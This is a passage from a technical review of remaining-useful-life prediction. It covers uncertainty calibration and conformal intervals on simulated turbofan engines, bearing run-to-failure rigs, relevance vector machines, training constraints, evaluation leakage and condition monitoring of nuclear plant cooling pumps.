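| Bayesian, radial | 8.62 | 0.051 | 9.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 8.16 | 0.063 | 10.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.47 | 0.071 | 11.3 |
| Bayesian, local reparametrisation | 8.55 | 0.076 | 9.0 |
| Bayesian, Flipout | 8.24 | 0.089 | 8.6 |

The methods were about equally accurate, and the simplest had the best calibration. Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout gave intervals that were too wide, and two of the Bayesian networks gave intervals that were too narrow. Most of the predicted uncertainty came from noise in the data, which decreased as the engines approached failure. Even the well-calibrated network with a variance output had 95 percent intervals about 34 flights wide, for engines that last fewer than 100 flights.

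Sharma (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines*, also trained a network with a variance output. The paper reports that 95 percent intervals covered between 93.5 and 95.2 percent of the true lives across the four C-MAPSS subsets. This does not fit well with its other figures for FD001, an average predicted standard deviation of 8.4 cycles and a best RMSE of 16.22. If the errors were normally distributed with that RMSE, 95 percent intervals of ±16.5 cycles would cover only about 69 percent of the true lives. A few very large errors, or much wider intervals for some engines than for others, could explain part of the gap, but the paper does not report coverage by engine or by stage of life, which would settle it.

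Abderrezek and colleagues chose their network's settings using both prediction error and interval quality, and report better intervals than with RMSE alone. The Winkler score, one measure of interval quality, penalises misses as well as width, because otherwise the narrowest intervals would score best. For a 95 percent interval, it is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside the interval. An interval from 40 to 80 cycles scores 40 if the engine has 70 cycles left and 240 if it has 85.

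Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) used this score in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, which compares 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Their C-MAPSS data come from the training files of FD001 and FD003, with remaining life capped at 125 cycles. When the test engines came from the same source as the training engines, the intervals from the four conformal methods contained the true remaining life about 95 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for a Gaussian process without conformal calibration.

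Lawal and colleagues also tested a form of data leakage that affects intervals. In one version they calibrated on whole engines that the model had not trained on, and in the other they chose calibration cycles at random, which split each engine's cycles between training and calibration. Both versions predicted the lives of new engines. The interval widths are converted here to cycles from shares of the 125-cycle range.

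| Method | Coverage, whole engines | Coverage, random cycles | Worst band, whole engines | Worst band, random cycles | Width, whole engines (cycles) | Width, random cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic conformal | 96% | 90% | 90% | 78% | 83 | 63 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 95% | 93% | 85% | 81% | 68 | 60 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 91% | 91% | 80% | 93 | 65 |

Calibrating on randomly chosen cycles made the intervals narrower and less reliable. A model predicts better on cycles from an engine it has trained on than on a new engine, so the calibration errors are too small. The problem appears only when the intervals are tested on new engines.

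Even in the careful version, the theory does not guarantee 95 percent coverage. The researchers trained on 70 percent of the engines in the source data and used a fifth of those for calibration, which is about 14 engines when the source is FD001. By the counting argument above, 14 engines are too few for a finite 95 percent interval. The researchers obtained one by ranking many cycles from each engine, but cycles from the same engine are not independent. Coverage was still close to 95 percent on average.

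### Why average coverage can mislead

The table's worst-band column gives the lowest coverage among five sets of test cycles, grouped by true remaining life. Conformalised quantile regression covered 95 percent of test cycles overall but only 85 percent in its worst group. Lawal and colleagues do not say which group that was.

Average coverage can hide a much larger shortfall in the cycles just before an engine fails. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 predictions, 100 of them made in the last 20 cycles before failure. That share is realistic because the training engines in FD001 last 206 cycles on average. The results might be as follows.

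| Predictions | Number | Inside the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 cycles left | 900 | 880 | 97.8% |
| 20 cycles left or fewer | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Overall, the method's intervals contain the true remaining life exactly as often as they should. But near failure, when an operator has to decide whether the engine can fly again, three in ten miss it. The overall rate still meets the target because the intervals for healthy engines, where a miss matters little, are slightly too wide.

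Basora and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. As their test engines approached failure, the Bayesian networks' errors and intervals both shrank, but calibration became sharply worse at the very end. Averages over flight types were also misleading. The Bayesian networks and the network with a variance output were both very well calibrated on short flights but far too confident on long ones, even though long flights made up 62 percent of the training data.

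Intervals of constant width usually have the opposite problem near failure. They contain nearly every true remaining life but are much too wide to be useful, because predictions get more accurate as failure approaches.

Researchers can calibrate prediction intervals for the point of a maintenance decision. For each calibration engine, they record the error at the first cycle where the predicted life drops to 20 cycles or fewer. They rank these errors to set an interval for a new engine at the same point. One hundred run-to-failure records provide 100 errors, though an engine that fails before its prediction drops to 20 has to count as a miss. The coverage guarantee then applies at the decision point, but only on average over engines. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (2021), which applies conformal methods to censored survival times, notes that the guarantee does not extend to each kind of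 individual.

Airlines would find any such calibration difficult, because a censored record gives no error to rank.

### When the engines in use differ from the calibration engines

Calibration fails when operating conditions change, because the ranked errors no longer represent the errors on the engines in use. Suppose an airline calibrates on short routes, finds that 95 percent of errors are below 15 flights, and then moves the engines to longer routes, where errors are twice as large. If the errors follow a bell curve, the interval of ±15 flights now covers about 67 percent of them. The calibration data contain no sign of the change, so the airline would discover it only after enough engines had failed.

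A network's own uncertainty may not rise on unfamiliar engines. Basora and colleagues identified three test engines whose wear went beyond anything in the training data. All six methods estimated slightly lower uncertainty for these engines than for the other test engines, even though their errors on them were large. Three engines is a small sample, but the result is a strong warning because it was the same for every method.

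Lawal and colleagues tested how the methods handle a fault missing from the training data by training on FD001, where only the compressor wears, and testing on FD003, where the fan can wear too. The typical error grew by a factor of about 1.4. Among the 11 methods that always give an interval, coverage ranged from 53 to 99 percent. Basic conformal prediction with whole-engine calibration still had 94 percent coverage, probably because its intervals were already so wide.

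Results were much worse on five other datasets, where the test conditions lay entirely outside the training range and average coverage was 46 percent. In one, researchers trained the models on buildings with up to 25 percent glazing and tested them on buildings with 40 percent. Methods based on decision trees give the same prediction for every value beyond the edge of their training data, so they underestimated the heating load, and their 95 percent intervals covered only 2 to 4 percent of the true values. Tuning the methods more carefully on the training data did not consistently help in such cases. An engine model would have a comparable problem on flights longer or hotter than any in its records.

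Weighted conformal prediction corrects for some changes by giving more weight to calibration engines that resemble the new one. The new engine's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. If the new engine has more than 5 percent of the total weight, the method cannot give a finite 95 percent interval. Suppose 95 of 100 calibration engines flew short routes and have a weight of 0.1 each, while the other five flew long routes and have a weight of 1 each, as does the new engine. The total is 9.5 + 5 + 1 = 15.5, and the new engine's share is 6.5 percent. The method gives no finite interval despite the 100 calibration engines, because only five are comparable to the new one.

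In the test on FD003, this method gave no interval for 37 percent of the cycles, and its intervals contained the true remaining life for 97 percent of the rest. On the five datasets beyond the training range, it gave no interval 98 percent of the time. When there is no interval, an operator can inspect the engine. But the weights depend only on the sensor readings, so the method can't correct for a new fault that produces familiar readings and a shorter life.

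### What a planner can do with an interval

Suppose an engine has a predicted life of 60 flights with a standard deviation of 15, and the workshop has free slots after 25 and 50 flights. If the errors follow a bell curve, the engine has a 1 percent chance of failing before the first slot and a 25 percent chance of failing before the second. The planner can keep it flying until the first slot and replace it then. But if the model is overconfident and the true standard deviation is 30, the chance of failing before the first slot is 12 percent, which is 12 times the risk the planner intended to accept.

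An airline can also add calibrated probabilities across its fleet to estimate how many spare engines it will need. If 40 engines each have a 25 percent chance of needing replacement in the next quarter, it should expect to need about ten spares. De Pater (2024), in *If it ain't broke, don't fix it*, uses probability distributions from Monte Carlo dropout to schedule engine replacements.

Zhang and colleagues, whose compressor intervals contained the true life close to 95 percent of the time, suggest the simpler rule of removing a compressor when the lower limit of its interval crosses a safety threshold. For this rule, researchers can rank the signed errors, predicted minus actual life, so that only overestimates widen the margin. If the 96th smallest of 100 signed errors is 18 flights, a prediction of 60 flights gives a lower limit of 42, and the true life is below this limit at most 5 percent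 of the time.

A lower limit is useful only if it is far enough above zero. With a standard deviation of 30 flights, an operator who accepts a 1 percent risk of failure would have to replace the example engine immediately, losing 60 flights on average. With a standard deviation of 15, the engine could fly 25 more. In the C-MAPSS test, the basic conformal intervals extended about 41 cycles either side of the prediction. For an engine with a predicted life of 41 cycles or fewer, the lower limit is therefore zero, and an operator can't use the interval to tell it from an engine about to fail.

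*Conformalized Survival Analysis* defends wide intervals because they show how little can be learned from the data and so prevent overconfidence. This is a good reason to report them, but whether they save money depends on the maintenance schedule they would replace. The shortest life among the FD001 training engines is 128 cycles and the average is 206, so replacing every engine at 128 cycles would waste 78 cycles on average. Replacing engines when the lower limit reaches zero would waste about 41, so even this wide interval would be better than the fixed schedule on these simulated engines, provided that the predictions are right on average and the coverage holds.

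Engineers could also rely on the confident predictions and examine only the others. For all six methods that Basora and colleagues tested, the error fell steadily as they discarded the least certain predictions. But engineers would not have examined the predictions for the three unfamiliar engines, because those were among the confident ones.

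## Bearings run to failure on test rigs

Bearings on a test rig physically break, so their records reflect how real metal and lubricant behave, whereas NASA's simulated engines wear according to formulas that engineers chose. A rolling bearing has an inner and an outer ring, balls or rollers between them, and a cage that keeps the balls or rollers apart. Damage can start in any of these parts.

### Two rigs and their failure rules

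*PRONOSTIA* (Nectoux, Gouriveau and colleagues, 2012) describes a rig at the FEMTO-ST institute in Besançon, France, that wears out a healthy ball bearing within hours. A 250-watt motor turns the inner ring, and a pneumatic jack presses on the outer ring through a lever. All three test conditions put at least the bearing's maximum dynamic load of 4,000 N on it. Two accelerometers at right angles measure vibration, and a third sensor measures temperature.

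The other widely used set, XJTU-SY, comes from Xi'an Jiaotong University and Changxing Sumyoung Technology. *Local-Global Feature Mixer and Trend-Guided Consistent Learning for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (Park and Bae, 2026) gives the settings of both rigs.

| | PRONOSTIA | XJTU-SY |
|---|---|---|
| Bearings | 17 | 15 |
| Condition 1 | 1,800 rpm, 4,000 N | 2,100 rpm, 12,000 N |
| Condition 2 | 1,650 rpm, 4,200 N | 2,250 rpm, 11,000 N |
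| Condition 3 | 1,500 rpm, 5,000 N | 2,400 rpm, 10,000 N |
| Vibration record | 0.1 s every 10 s | 1.28 s every minute |
| Readings per second | 25,600 | 25,600 |

Researchers usually count a PRONOSTIA bearing as failed when its vibration reaches 20 g, or 20 times the acceleration of gravity. An, Choi and Kim (2018), in *Remaining useful life prediction of rolling element bearings*, use this rule but note that the vibration at the end of a record is often below 20 g. The XJTU-SY rule counts a bearing as failed when its peak vibration exceeds ten times its peak in healthy running. The two rules can give the same bearing different lives, because the XJTU-SY threshold is 10 g for a bearing with a healthy peak of 1 g and 30 g for one with a healthy peak of 3 g.

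### Identical bearings, very different lives

An and colleagues plot two PRONOSTIA bearings of the same type that ran under condition 1. One lasted about 2,800 records (7.8 hours) and the other about 870 (2.4 hours).

Under condition 2 the spread is wider. Park and Bae list full lives of 230 and 751 records for two of the seven bearings, which is 2,300 and 7,510 seconds. An and colleagues' figures imply a life of about 19,500 seconds for a third, more than eight times the shortest. Some tables show smaller numbers because they list the lengths of test recordings that the organisers of a 2012 competition cut short before the bearings failed.

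Bearing lifetimes vary even more in XJTU-SY. Plots in *Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Remaining Useful Life Prediction Based on Conformal Prediction*, by Wang, Vidal and Pozo, show one bearing under condition 3 failing after about 110 minutes and another after about 2,500.

Standard life formulas do not help much here. For ball bearings, the life that 90 percent should reach is

L10 = (rated load / actual load)³ million revolutions

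At 4,000 N this gives a life of one million revolutions, or 9.3 hours at 1,800 rpm, but the longest-lived bearing on the PRONOSTIA rig lasted just under eight hours. Nectoux and colleagues report the same mismatch. They also say that the vibration frequencies that usually indicate a damaged ring or cage are hard to find in their data because several parts may fail at the same time.

An and colleagues looked for a signal that differs between short-lived and long-lived bearings from the start. They sorted the vibration amplitudes at each frequency into bins and computed the entropy, which is high when the values spread evenly over many bins:

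H = −Σ p × log₂ p

p is the share of the values in each bin. In all 14 bearings from conditions 1 and 2, the entropy at frequencies around 4,000 Hz fell as the bearing wore, and bearings with a higher maximum entropy lived longer. A line fitted to six bearings gave maximum entropy = 1.70 + 0.0019 × life in records. One of the six had a maximum of 5.08, which corresponds to a life of 1,780 records. Its planned removal, at 90 percent of its true life, was at record 1,759. This close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the line was fitted partly to this bearing.

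The method was tested on the other eight bearings. For seven of them, replacing each bearing once its predicted remaining life fell below 50 records would have used an average of 56 percent of its life with the more cautious of two predictions, and 78 percent with the more optimistic one. The eighth lasted only 230 records and failed before the method could produce a stable prediction, although on a machine that people depend on, a warning matters most for a bearing that fails this early.

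### The relevance vector machine

With so few bearings, researchers have often preferred methods that need little data and state their uncertainty. Tipping's relevance vector machine (RVM), from *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine* (2001), is one. It predicts a quantity, such as the vibration level at time x, as a weighted sum of kernels:

y(x) = w₁K(x, x₁) + … + w_N K(x, x_N) + noise

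Each training example has its own kernel. A common choice is the bell-shaped

K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2r²)

which equals 1 at the example and drops to almost zero a few widths r away. With as many weights as examples, the sum could reproduce every point exactly, including the noise. To prevent this, the method assumes at the outset that each weight wᵢ is probably near zero, with a variance of 1/αᵢ. The number αᵢ is the weight's precision, and every weight has its own. Training has four steps.

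1. The computer starts with a moderate value for every αᵢ and for the noise variance σ².
2. It computes the covariance and the mean of the weights given the data, Σ = (A + ΦᵀΦ/σ²)⁻¹ and μ = ΣΦᵀy/σ². Φ holds the value of every kernel at every training example, and A has the precisions on its diagonal.
3. It adjusts the precisions and the noise variance so that the observed data become more probable. The new αᵢ is (1 − αᵢΣᵢᵢ)/μᵢ².
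4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the values settle. When a kernel does not help to explain the data, its precision grows without limit, which forces its weight to zero, and the computer deletes it.

Usually only a few kernels survive, and their training examples are the relevance vectors. The prediction at a new point has the variance

variance = σ² + φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x)

where φ(x) lists the values of the surviving kernels at x. The first term is the noise in the data, and the second is the model's uncertainty about its own weights.

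### Most confident where it knows least

The second term is a problem when the RVM forecasts. Far from the training data, every bell-shaped kernel is close to zero, so φ(x) is too, and the model's uncertainty almost disappears.

Suppose a bearing's vibration rises by 0.5 g per hour and the RVM is trained on the first four hours. Training leaves two kernels, centred at hours 1 and 4, with a width of 1.5 hours and weights of 0.23 and 1.97. The noise variance is 0.01, and for simplicity the two weights have independent errors with a variance of 0.04 each.

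| Hour | True level (g) | Predicted level (g) | Model's part of the variance | 95% interval, half-width (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.0407 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.58 | 0.0257 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.81 | 0.0068 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.06 | 0.0000 | 0.20 |

The model predicts no vibration four hours after the data end, and its interval there is less than half as wide as at hour 4. If the failure threshold is 3 g, the bearing fails at hour 6, but the forecast never reaches 3 g. An operator who trusted the interval would wrongly conclude that the bearing was no longer damaged.

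Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005), in *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*, proposed adding a kernel centred on the new point at prediction time. If that point is far from the training data, the data barely constrain the kernel's weight, so its full prior variance enters the prediction. With a prior variance of 0.25, the half-width at hour 8 grows from 0.20 to 1.0 g. The interval now widens with distance, as it should, but it still misses the true level because the predicted mean remains near zero. The method also has to keep all the training data, so it loses part of the RVM's efficiency.

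A Gaussian process, which keeps a kernel for every example, avoids the shrinking variance too, although its mean also returns to a fixed value. Engineers can instead use functions that do not decay, such as a straight line. If the slope in the example is 0.5 g per hour with a standard error of 0.05, the forecast for hour 8 is 4.0 g with a half-width of 0.81 g. This works only if the damage keeps growing linearly.

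*Combining Relevance Vector Machines and exponential regression for bearing residual life estimation* (Di Maio, Tsui and Zio, 2012) uses a relevance vector machine to select a few significant points from the vibration history of partly degraded thrust ball bearings. The method then fits an exponential curve through these points, extends it to estimate the remaining life, and updates it as data arrive. On the study's data, it did better than the other model-based methods tested. The paper also reports the prognostic horizon, which few studies do.

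Saha, Goebel and colleagues studied lithium-ion cells, whose internal resistance rises with age, in *Prognostics Methods for Battery Health Monitoring Using a Bayesian Framework* (2009). They used the RVM to turn noisy measurements from ageing cells into smooth curves, then fitted an exponential growth model to the curves. A particle filter, the method used on the helicopter gearbox plate, tracked the state of a cell and ran the growth model forward to the end of the cell's life. The uncertainty grows with the length of the forecast because the particles spread out.

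### The 2012 challenge

The PRONOSTIA data became public through a competition at the 2012 conference on prognostics of the IEEE, an engineering society. Entrants received the full records of six bearings and the first part of the records of 11 others, and had to predict how long those 11 would last. The score for each bearing depends on the percentage error:

E = 100 × (actual life − predicted life) / actual life

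score = 0.5^(E/20) for early predictions

score = 0.5^(|E|/5) for late predictions

A perfect prediction scores 1, and one that is 20 percent early or 5 percent late scores 0.5. The final score is the average over the 11 bearings. Unlike the NASA score, this measure depends on how much life remains. A prediction 10 minutes late scores 0.5 if the bearing has 200 minutes left, and 0.001 if it has 20.

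The academic winners, Sutrisno, Oh and colleagues (2012) of the University of Maryland, developed three methods from the six training bearings. According to An and colleagues, the winners' health indicator was the average of the five highest vibration readings. Later papers put the winning score at about 0.31. The best entry was still far from accurate, since a team would get the same score by being 34 percent early or 8 percent late on every bearing.

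Wang (2012) of GE Global Research won the professional category. The algorithm checked for the characteristic frequencies of bearing damage and used one prediction method for bearings with a detected fault and another for those without. This suited the data because many of the bearings showed no clear change until shortly before failure.

The results in later papers are hard to compare with these because many choose their own training and test bearings, and some change the formula. Park and Bae print the formula without the factor of 100, so a prediction 50 percent late would score 0.93 instead of 0.001.

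### Unseen loads and another rig

Papers on more recent networks report small errors on both rigs, usually as a share of the bearing's life. What that share means depends on when the countdown starts. *Robust-MBDL* (Tran, Vu and colleagues, 2023) starts one of its two countdowns when two successive readings leave the healthy range. Wang, Vidal and Pozo require three successive readings. On one XJTU-SY bearing that lasted about 2,500 minutes, their alarm came at around minute 2,350, so their model predicted only about the last 7 percent of the bearing's life.

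In *CARLE*, Razzaq and Zhao (2025) use the XJTU-SY data and define remaining useful life as falling linearly from the start of each test. Their network computes seven features from each sensor's vibration signal and passes them through convolutional layers, attention and an LSTM. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, makes the final prediction. They train the model on condition 1 and test it on the other two without retraining.

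A model that ignores the sensors and always predicts 0.5 provides a baseline for these errors. If the true value falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, the model's average error is 0.25. The next table compares this baseline with the network's errors, averaged over the five bearings in each condition.

| Test on XJTU-SY | Average error (share of life) |
|---|---|
| Condition 1, the training condition | 0.057 |
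| Condition 2 | 0.113 |
| Condition 3 | 0.192 |
| Always answering 0.5 | 0.250 |

The condition 1 error makes the network look better than it is, because the network had trained on those bearings. The loads and speeds in the table also differ little. Bearings in condition 3 turn 14 percent faster than those in condition 1 and carry a 17 percent lighter load, yet the error more than tripled and came close to that of the constant guess. On one of the five bearings, the network did worse than the constant guess. Razzaq and Zhao credit much of the network's success on unseen loads to residual connections, which are shortcuts between its layers. But on XJTU-SY, the version without these connections did slightly better on both unseen conditions, with average errors of 0.110 and 0.179.

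They also trained the network on PRONOSTIA and tested it on XJTU-SY. The average error was 0.292, or 0.280 after they adjusted the features to have similar averages and correlations on both rigs. Always predicting 0.5 would have given a smaller error than either, so nothing useful about remaining life had carried over.

### Forcing the predicted life to fall

A network that judges each window separately may predict 40 minutes now and 55 minutes later. Under constant load this is impossible, and researchers try to train it out. The most common way is to add a penalty to the training error:

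total error = squared prediction error + λ × [max(0, new prediction − previous prediction)]²

The penalty is zero when the predicted remaining life falls or stays level, and λ sets its weight. If a bearing's predicted share of life remaining rises from 0.40 to 0.55 between two windows, the penalty is λ × 0.15² = 0.0225λ.

Wang and colleagues trained a Transformer with and without this penalty on 11 XJTU-SY bearings, testing on each in turn after training on others. The penalty lowered the average RMSE from 0.143 to 0.139. It reduced the error on six bearings and increased it on five, and about nine tenths of the net gain came from one bearing.

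*Remaining Useful Life Prediction Using Constraint-Guided Learning with Limited Physical Knowledge* (Lemmens, Rombouts and colleagues, 2026) compared two constraints on two rigs. The monotonic constraint requires the predicted life to fall over time, and the energy constraint requires it to fall when the vibration gets stronger. Each constraint was applied as a penalty and through an optimiser that changes the network's weights only when a prediction breaks a rule. The optimiser version was trained without the true remaining life. Its predictions had to satisfy the constraint, start near 1 in each record and end near 0.

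The second rig belongs to the research centre Flanders Make. Each test bearing started with a small dent in its outer ring, and the tests stopped at 20 g. The table shows the RMSE as a share of life for two test bearings per rig, using the middle of the three penalty weights tried.

| Training | PRONOSTIA, bearing 1-3 | PRONOSTIA, bearing 1-4 | Flanders Make, first bearing | Flanders Make, second bearing |
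|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.165 | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.135 |
| Monotonic penalty | 0.183 | 0.209 | 0.148 | 0.114 |
| Monotonic rule, no true lives | 0.125 | 0.180 | 0.247 | 0.223 |
| Energy penalty | 0.174 | 0.200 | 0.134 | 0.097 |
| Energy rule, no true lives | 0.526 | 0.509 | 0.250 | 0.200 |

The monotonic rule gave the lowest error on PRONOSTIA and nearly the highest on the Flanders Make rig. Lemmens and colleagues attribute this to how the vibration develops. In the PRONOSTIA record they show, the vibration hardly changes until just before failure, so a network with no other guidance predicts a smooth decline from 1 to 0, which happens to match the straight-line labels. On the Flanders Make rig, the vibration rises in mid-life, and the predicted life drops too early.

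The energy constraint did the opposite, improving predictions where the vibration grew steadily and making them much worse where it stayed flat. An engineer would need to know how a bearing's vibration develops before choosing a constraint, and this is often unknown under a new load.

A prediction that falls smoothly can still be unsafe, because it can overestimate the remaining life at every step. The monotonic constraint is also valid only under steady use. When a pilot or plant operator reduces the load, the remaining life increases, and a network trained never to raise its prediction would miss this. Lemmens and colleagues leave changing operating conditions to future work.

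Constraints can also help methods that forecast a health indicator until it reaches a failure threshold. Some of these forecasts never reach it, like the RVM's in the example above. Park and Bae train their model partly on its own multi-step forecasts, with a term that pulls the forecasts towards the bearing's past trend. They also propose reporting how often a forecast fails to reach the threshold within 500 steps, because an average error can hide these cases.

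### Intervals for unfamiliar bearings

Wang and colleagues also measured how often their prediction intervals contained the true value. With Monte Carlo dropout, the 95 percent intervals contained it only 48 percent of the time. Conformal calibration on records from other bearings raised this to 94 percent, but the average width grew from 0.21 to 0.74 of the whole range from 1 to 0, which makes the intervals of little use to a planner.

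Coverage on individual bearings ranged from 78 to 100 percent. Guaranteeing a 95 percent interval requires at least 19 bearings for calibration, but only ten other bearings were available for training and calibration combined, so the researchers ranked many errors from each bearing instead of one. They also excluded four of the 15 bearings, citing irregular damage without a clear trend. An operator cannot exclude such bearings, and the intervals would probably be least reliable for them.

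An interval should widen when a bearing is unlike those in the training set. Networks often fail at this because their internal layers can map an unfamiliar input to almost the same numbers as a familiar one. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (Razzaq and Zhao, 2026) tries to prevent this by limiting how much each layer can stretch or shrink the differences between inputs. Each layer adds a correction to its input, and the method keeps the change in the correction below a fraction α of the change in the input. After n layers, the distance between two inputs is between (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ times its original value. With α = 0.5 and two layers, the range is 0.25 to 2.25. Because the lower bound is above zero, two different inputs can't be mapped to the same point.

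One version has a Gaussian process as its final layer, whose variance grows with distance from the training examples. The other predicts the parameters of a distribution over both the mean and the variance. Both also train against a physical model of fatigue, wear and lubrication.

The researchers trained on four PRONOSTIA bearings from condition 1 and used another bearing as the unfamiliar case. It had run under the same load and speed, so the test gives little evidence of performance under new conditions. The second version had an RMSE of about 0.040 and the Gaussian process version about 0.108. An ensemble of 30 ordinary networks with the same physical model had a lower RMSE than either, at 0.035. In a separate test on a single XJTU-SY bearing, from another rig, the Gaussian process version had an RMSE of about 0.18.

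It is less clear whether the uncertainty behaves as intended. Razzaq and Zhao scored it with a new coefficient, instead of coverage, that measures how it responds to a change in the data. The coefficient was at most 0.47 on the unfamiliar bearing. When they distorted the inputs by amounts up to 1.0, the Gaussian process version's uncertainty hardly grew. They present this as robustness, but it could equally be a failure, because the method is designed to become less certain as inputs move away from the training data.

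### Testing on bearings the model has already seen

Some of the best published results on bearings come from data leakage. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in fault diagnosis, where a model tested on bearings from its training set can recognise the bearing instead of the fault.

The practice is widespread. An earlier review that Vieira and colleagues cite found that 40 of 41 studies of the most popular diagnosis dataset, from Case Western Reserve University, had a design open to this problem. Another review examined 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that only six split their data rigorously. Vieira and colleagues added 18 papers from 2025, most of which also had leakage.

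In several earlier experiments, accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 40 and 60 percent when researchers tested on new bearings. Part of that drop could have come from having fewer bearings to train on, because whole bearings were held back for testing. Vieira and colleagues therefore kept the trained model fixed and tested it both on recordings from bearings used in training and on recordings from new ones. Accuracy was still lower on the new bearings, and they attribute the gap to leakage. They also found that the number of different bearings in the training set strongly affected performance on new ones.

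Their study does not cover remaining life, but its lesson applies there too. PRONOSTIA has 17 bearings and XJTU-SY has 15, although each contains thousands of recordings. When a paper holds out two bearings for testing, one unusual bearing can determine which method scores best.

### From the rig to bearings in service

Both rigs shorten life by overloading the bearing, and each bearing runs at one load and one speed until it fails. Bearings in service usually last far longer and carry changing loads, and mechanics replace many of them before they fail. Varying the load during a test makes it more realistic, and Nectoux and colleagues planned this as a next step, but lighter loads make the test longer. Storage also becomes a problem for the method of An and colleagues, which needs the bearing's entire vibration history. They note that this would be a very large amount of data for a bearing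 in normal use. Predictions given as a share of life are as hard to use here as they were for the airliner compressors, because nobody knows the total life in advance.

In a small test, An and colleagues applied their entropy method to a NASA-hosted set of bearings that ran for 7 to 30 days under what they regard as normal loads, rather than for a few hours as on PRONOSTIA. Entropy fell on both rigs, but the PRONOSTIA bearings failed after drops of about 20 or 40 percent, and the longer-lived bearings after drops of 48 to 73 percent. A threshold from PRONOSTIA would therefore have retired the longer-lived bearings too early. A threshold of 65 percent would have been dangerous on PRONOSTIA, because all the bearings there would have failed before the method raised an alarm.

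## Nuclear plant components

The parts of a nuclear plant run for years or decades, unlike bearings on a test rig. Operators repair or replace most of them before they fail, so researchers have very few failures to learn from or test against.

### Candidate components and their present upkeep

| Component | How it ages | How operators look after it now |
|---|---|---|
| Circulating water pumps and motors | Bearings wear, shafts go out of line, moisture and salt get into windings | Replacement on a schedule |
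| Valves | Seats and moving parts wear | Tests at set intervals |
| Transformers | Heat breaks down the paper insulation | Oil samples and load limits |
| Cables | Heat and radiation make the insulation brittle | A fixed service life from accelerated ageing tests, plus electrical checks |
| Steam generator tubes | Walls wear thin or crack | Inspections during refuelling, and plugging of worn tubes |

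Much of the maintenance on nuclear plant components is done on a fixed schedule, regardless of the part's condition, and it is expensive. Agarwal, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Technologies Achieving Risk-Informed Condition-Based Predictive Maintenance Enhancing the Economic Performance*, put the average operating cost of US nuclear plants in 2019 at $30.42 per megawatt-hour, when wholesale electricity sold for about $22.

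Operators already make a simple life prediction for steam generator tubes, whose thin walls separate radioactive reactor water from the steam that drives the turbine. After each inspection, US operators have to show that the tubes they leave in service will hold until the next one. Suppose a tube could burst in an accident once it has lost 60 percent of its wall thickness. An inspection finds a loss of 30 percent, with a possible error of 8 percentage points, and the fastest-wearing tubes lose 6 more points before the next inspection. The loss could then reach 44 percent, so the tube can stay in service. This calculation does not give a failure date, but the operator only needs to know whether the tube will last until the next inspection.

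### Forecasting an accident is a different task

Some research on nuclear prognostics forecasts how an accident will develop instead of how long a part will last. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *A Fuzzy Reinforcement LSTM-based Longterm Prediction Model for Fault Conditions*, trained a recurrent network on simulations of a reactor with a broken main steam line, covering 20 break sizes. The network forecasts plant readings in 128 steps of ten seconds, or about 21 minutes ahead, to give operators time to respond.

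Such a network predicts how the plant will behave after something has broken, while a remaining life prediction concerns the months or years before a break. The evidence also differs, because researchers can simulate as many steam line breaks as they want and the physics of water and steam is well known, but few simulators reproduce the slow wear of a particular pump.

Li and colleagues also describe a study by Nguyen and colleagues (2020) that falls between the two tasks. It used one reading every three days to forecast the water level in a steam generator 45 days ahead. To predict remaining life from this forecast, engineers would need to know the failure threshold and which kind of damage changes the water level.

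### Circulating water pumps at Salem and Hope Creek

Agarwal and colleagues describe the best-documented US project, a collaboration between Idaho National Laboratory and the utility PSEG on the pumps that push cooling water through the condenser, where steam from the turbine turns back into water. The Salem plant has two reactors with six of these pumps each, and neighbouring Hope Creek has one reactor with four. The system is not safety-related, but a Salem reactor has to reduce power if one to three pumps are out and shut down if four or five are.

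The most common fault at Salem is fouling, in which grass and debris from the Delaware River block the condenser. In July 2018 the current in one pump's motor began to climb from 231 to 245 amps, and the water's temperature rise across the condenser grew from 14 to 16 °F. Workers cleaned the condenser a month later, and the reactor's output rose by 30 to 40 megawatts. If the full loss had continued all month, the plant would have produced about 28,000 fewer megawatt-hours, worth roughly $600,000 at the wholesale price above.

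The researchers wanted a model that learns from many pumps without collecting all the data in one place, a technique called federated learning.

1. They trained a separate classifier for each of Salem's six pairs of pumps. It labels the pumps healthy or unhealthy from seven inputs, which are the water's temperature rise, three motor temperatures, the ages of the motor and pump, and the week of the year.
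2. A central computer combined the six classifiers into one. Only the trained models had to travel, not the plant data.
3. Each pair continued training from the combined model.
4. The researchers applied the result to Hope Creek, a step known as transfer learning.

They did this with a small neural network and with a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the two classes. At Salem, the combined models classified 92 to almost 100 percent of the test readings correctly. The next table gives their accuracy on two pumps at Hope Creek. The second column shows the accuracy of a model that labels every reading "healthy", calculated from the number of readings in each class.

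| Hope Creek pump | Always answering "healthy" | Support vector machine, no retraining | Neural network, no retraining | Neural network, retrained at Hope Creek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 81% | 80% | 94% |
| C | 72% | 80% | 77% | 97% |

Without retraining, the models were only 5 to 14 percentage points better than always giving the same answer. One reason is that the same fault looks different at the two plants. At Hope Creek, which takes its water from a cooling tower basin, fouling showed up as a rise in pump discharge pressure, which was not one of the models' seven inputs.

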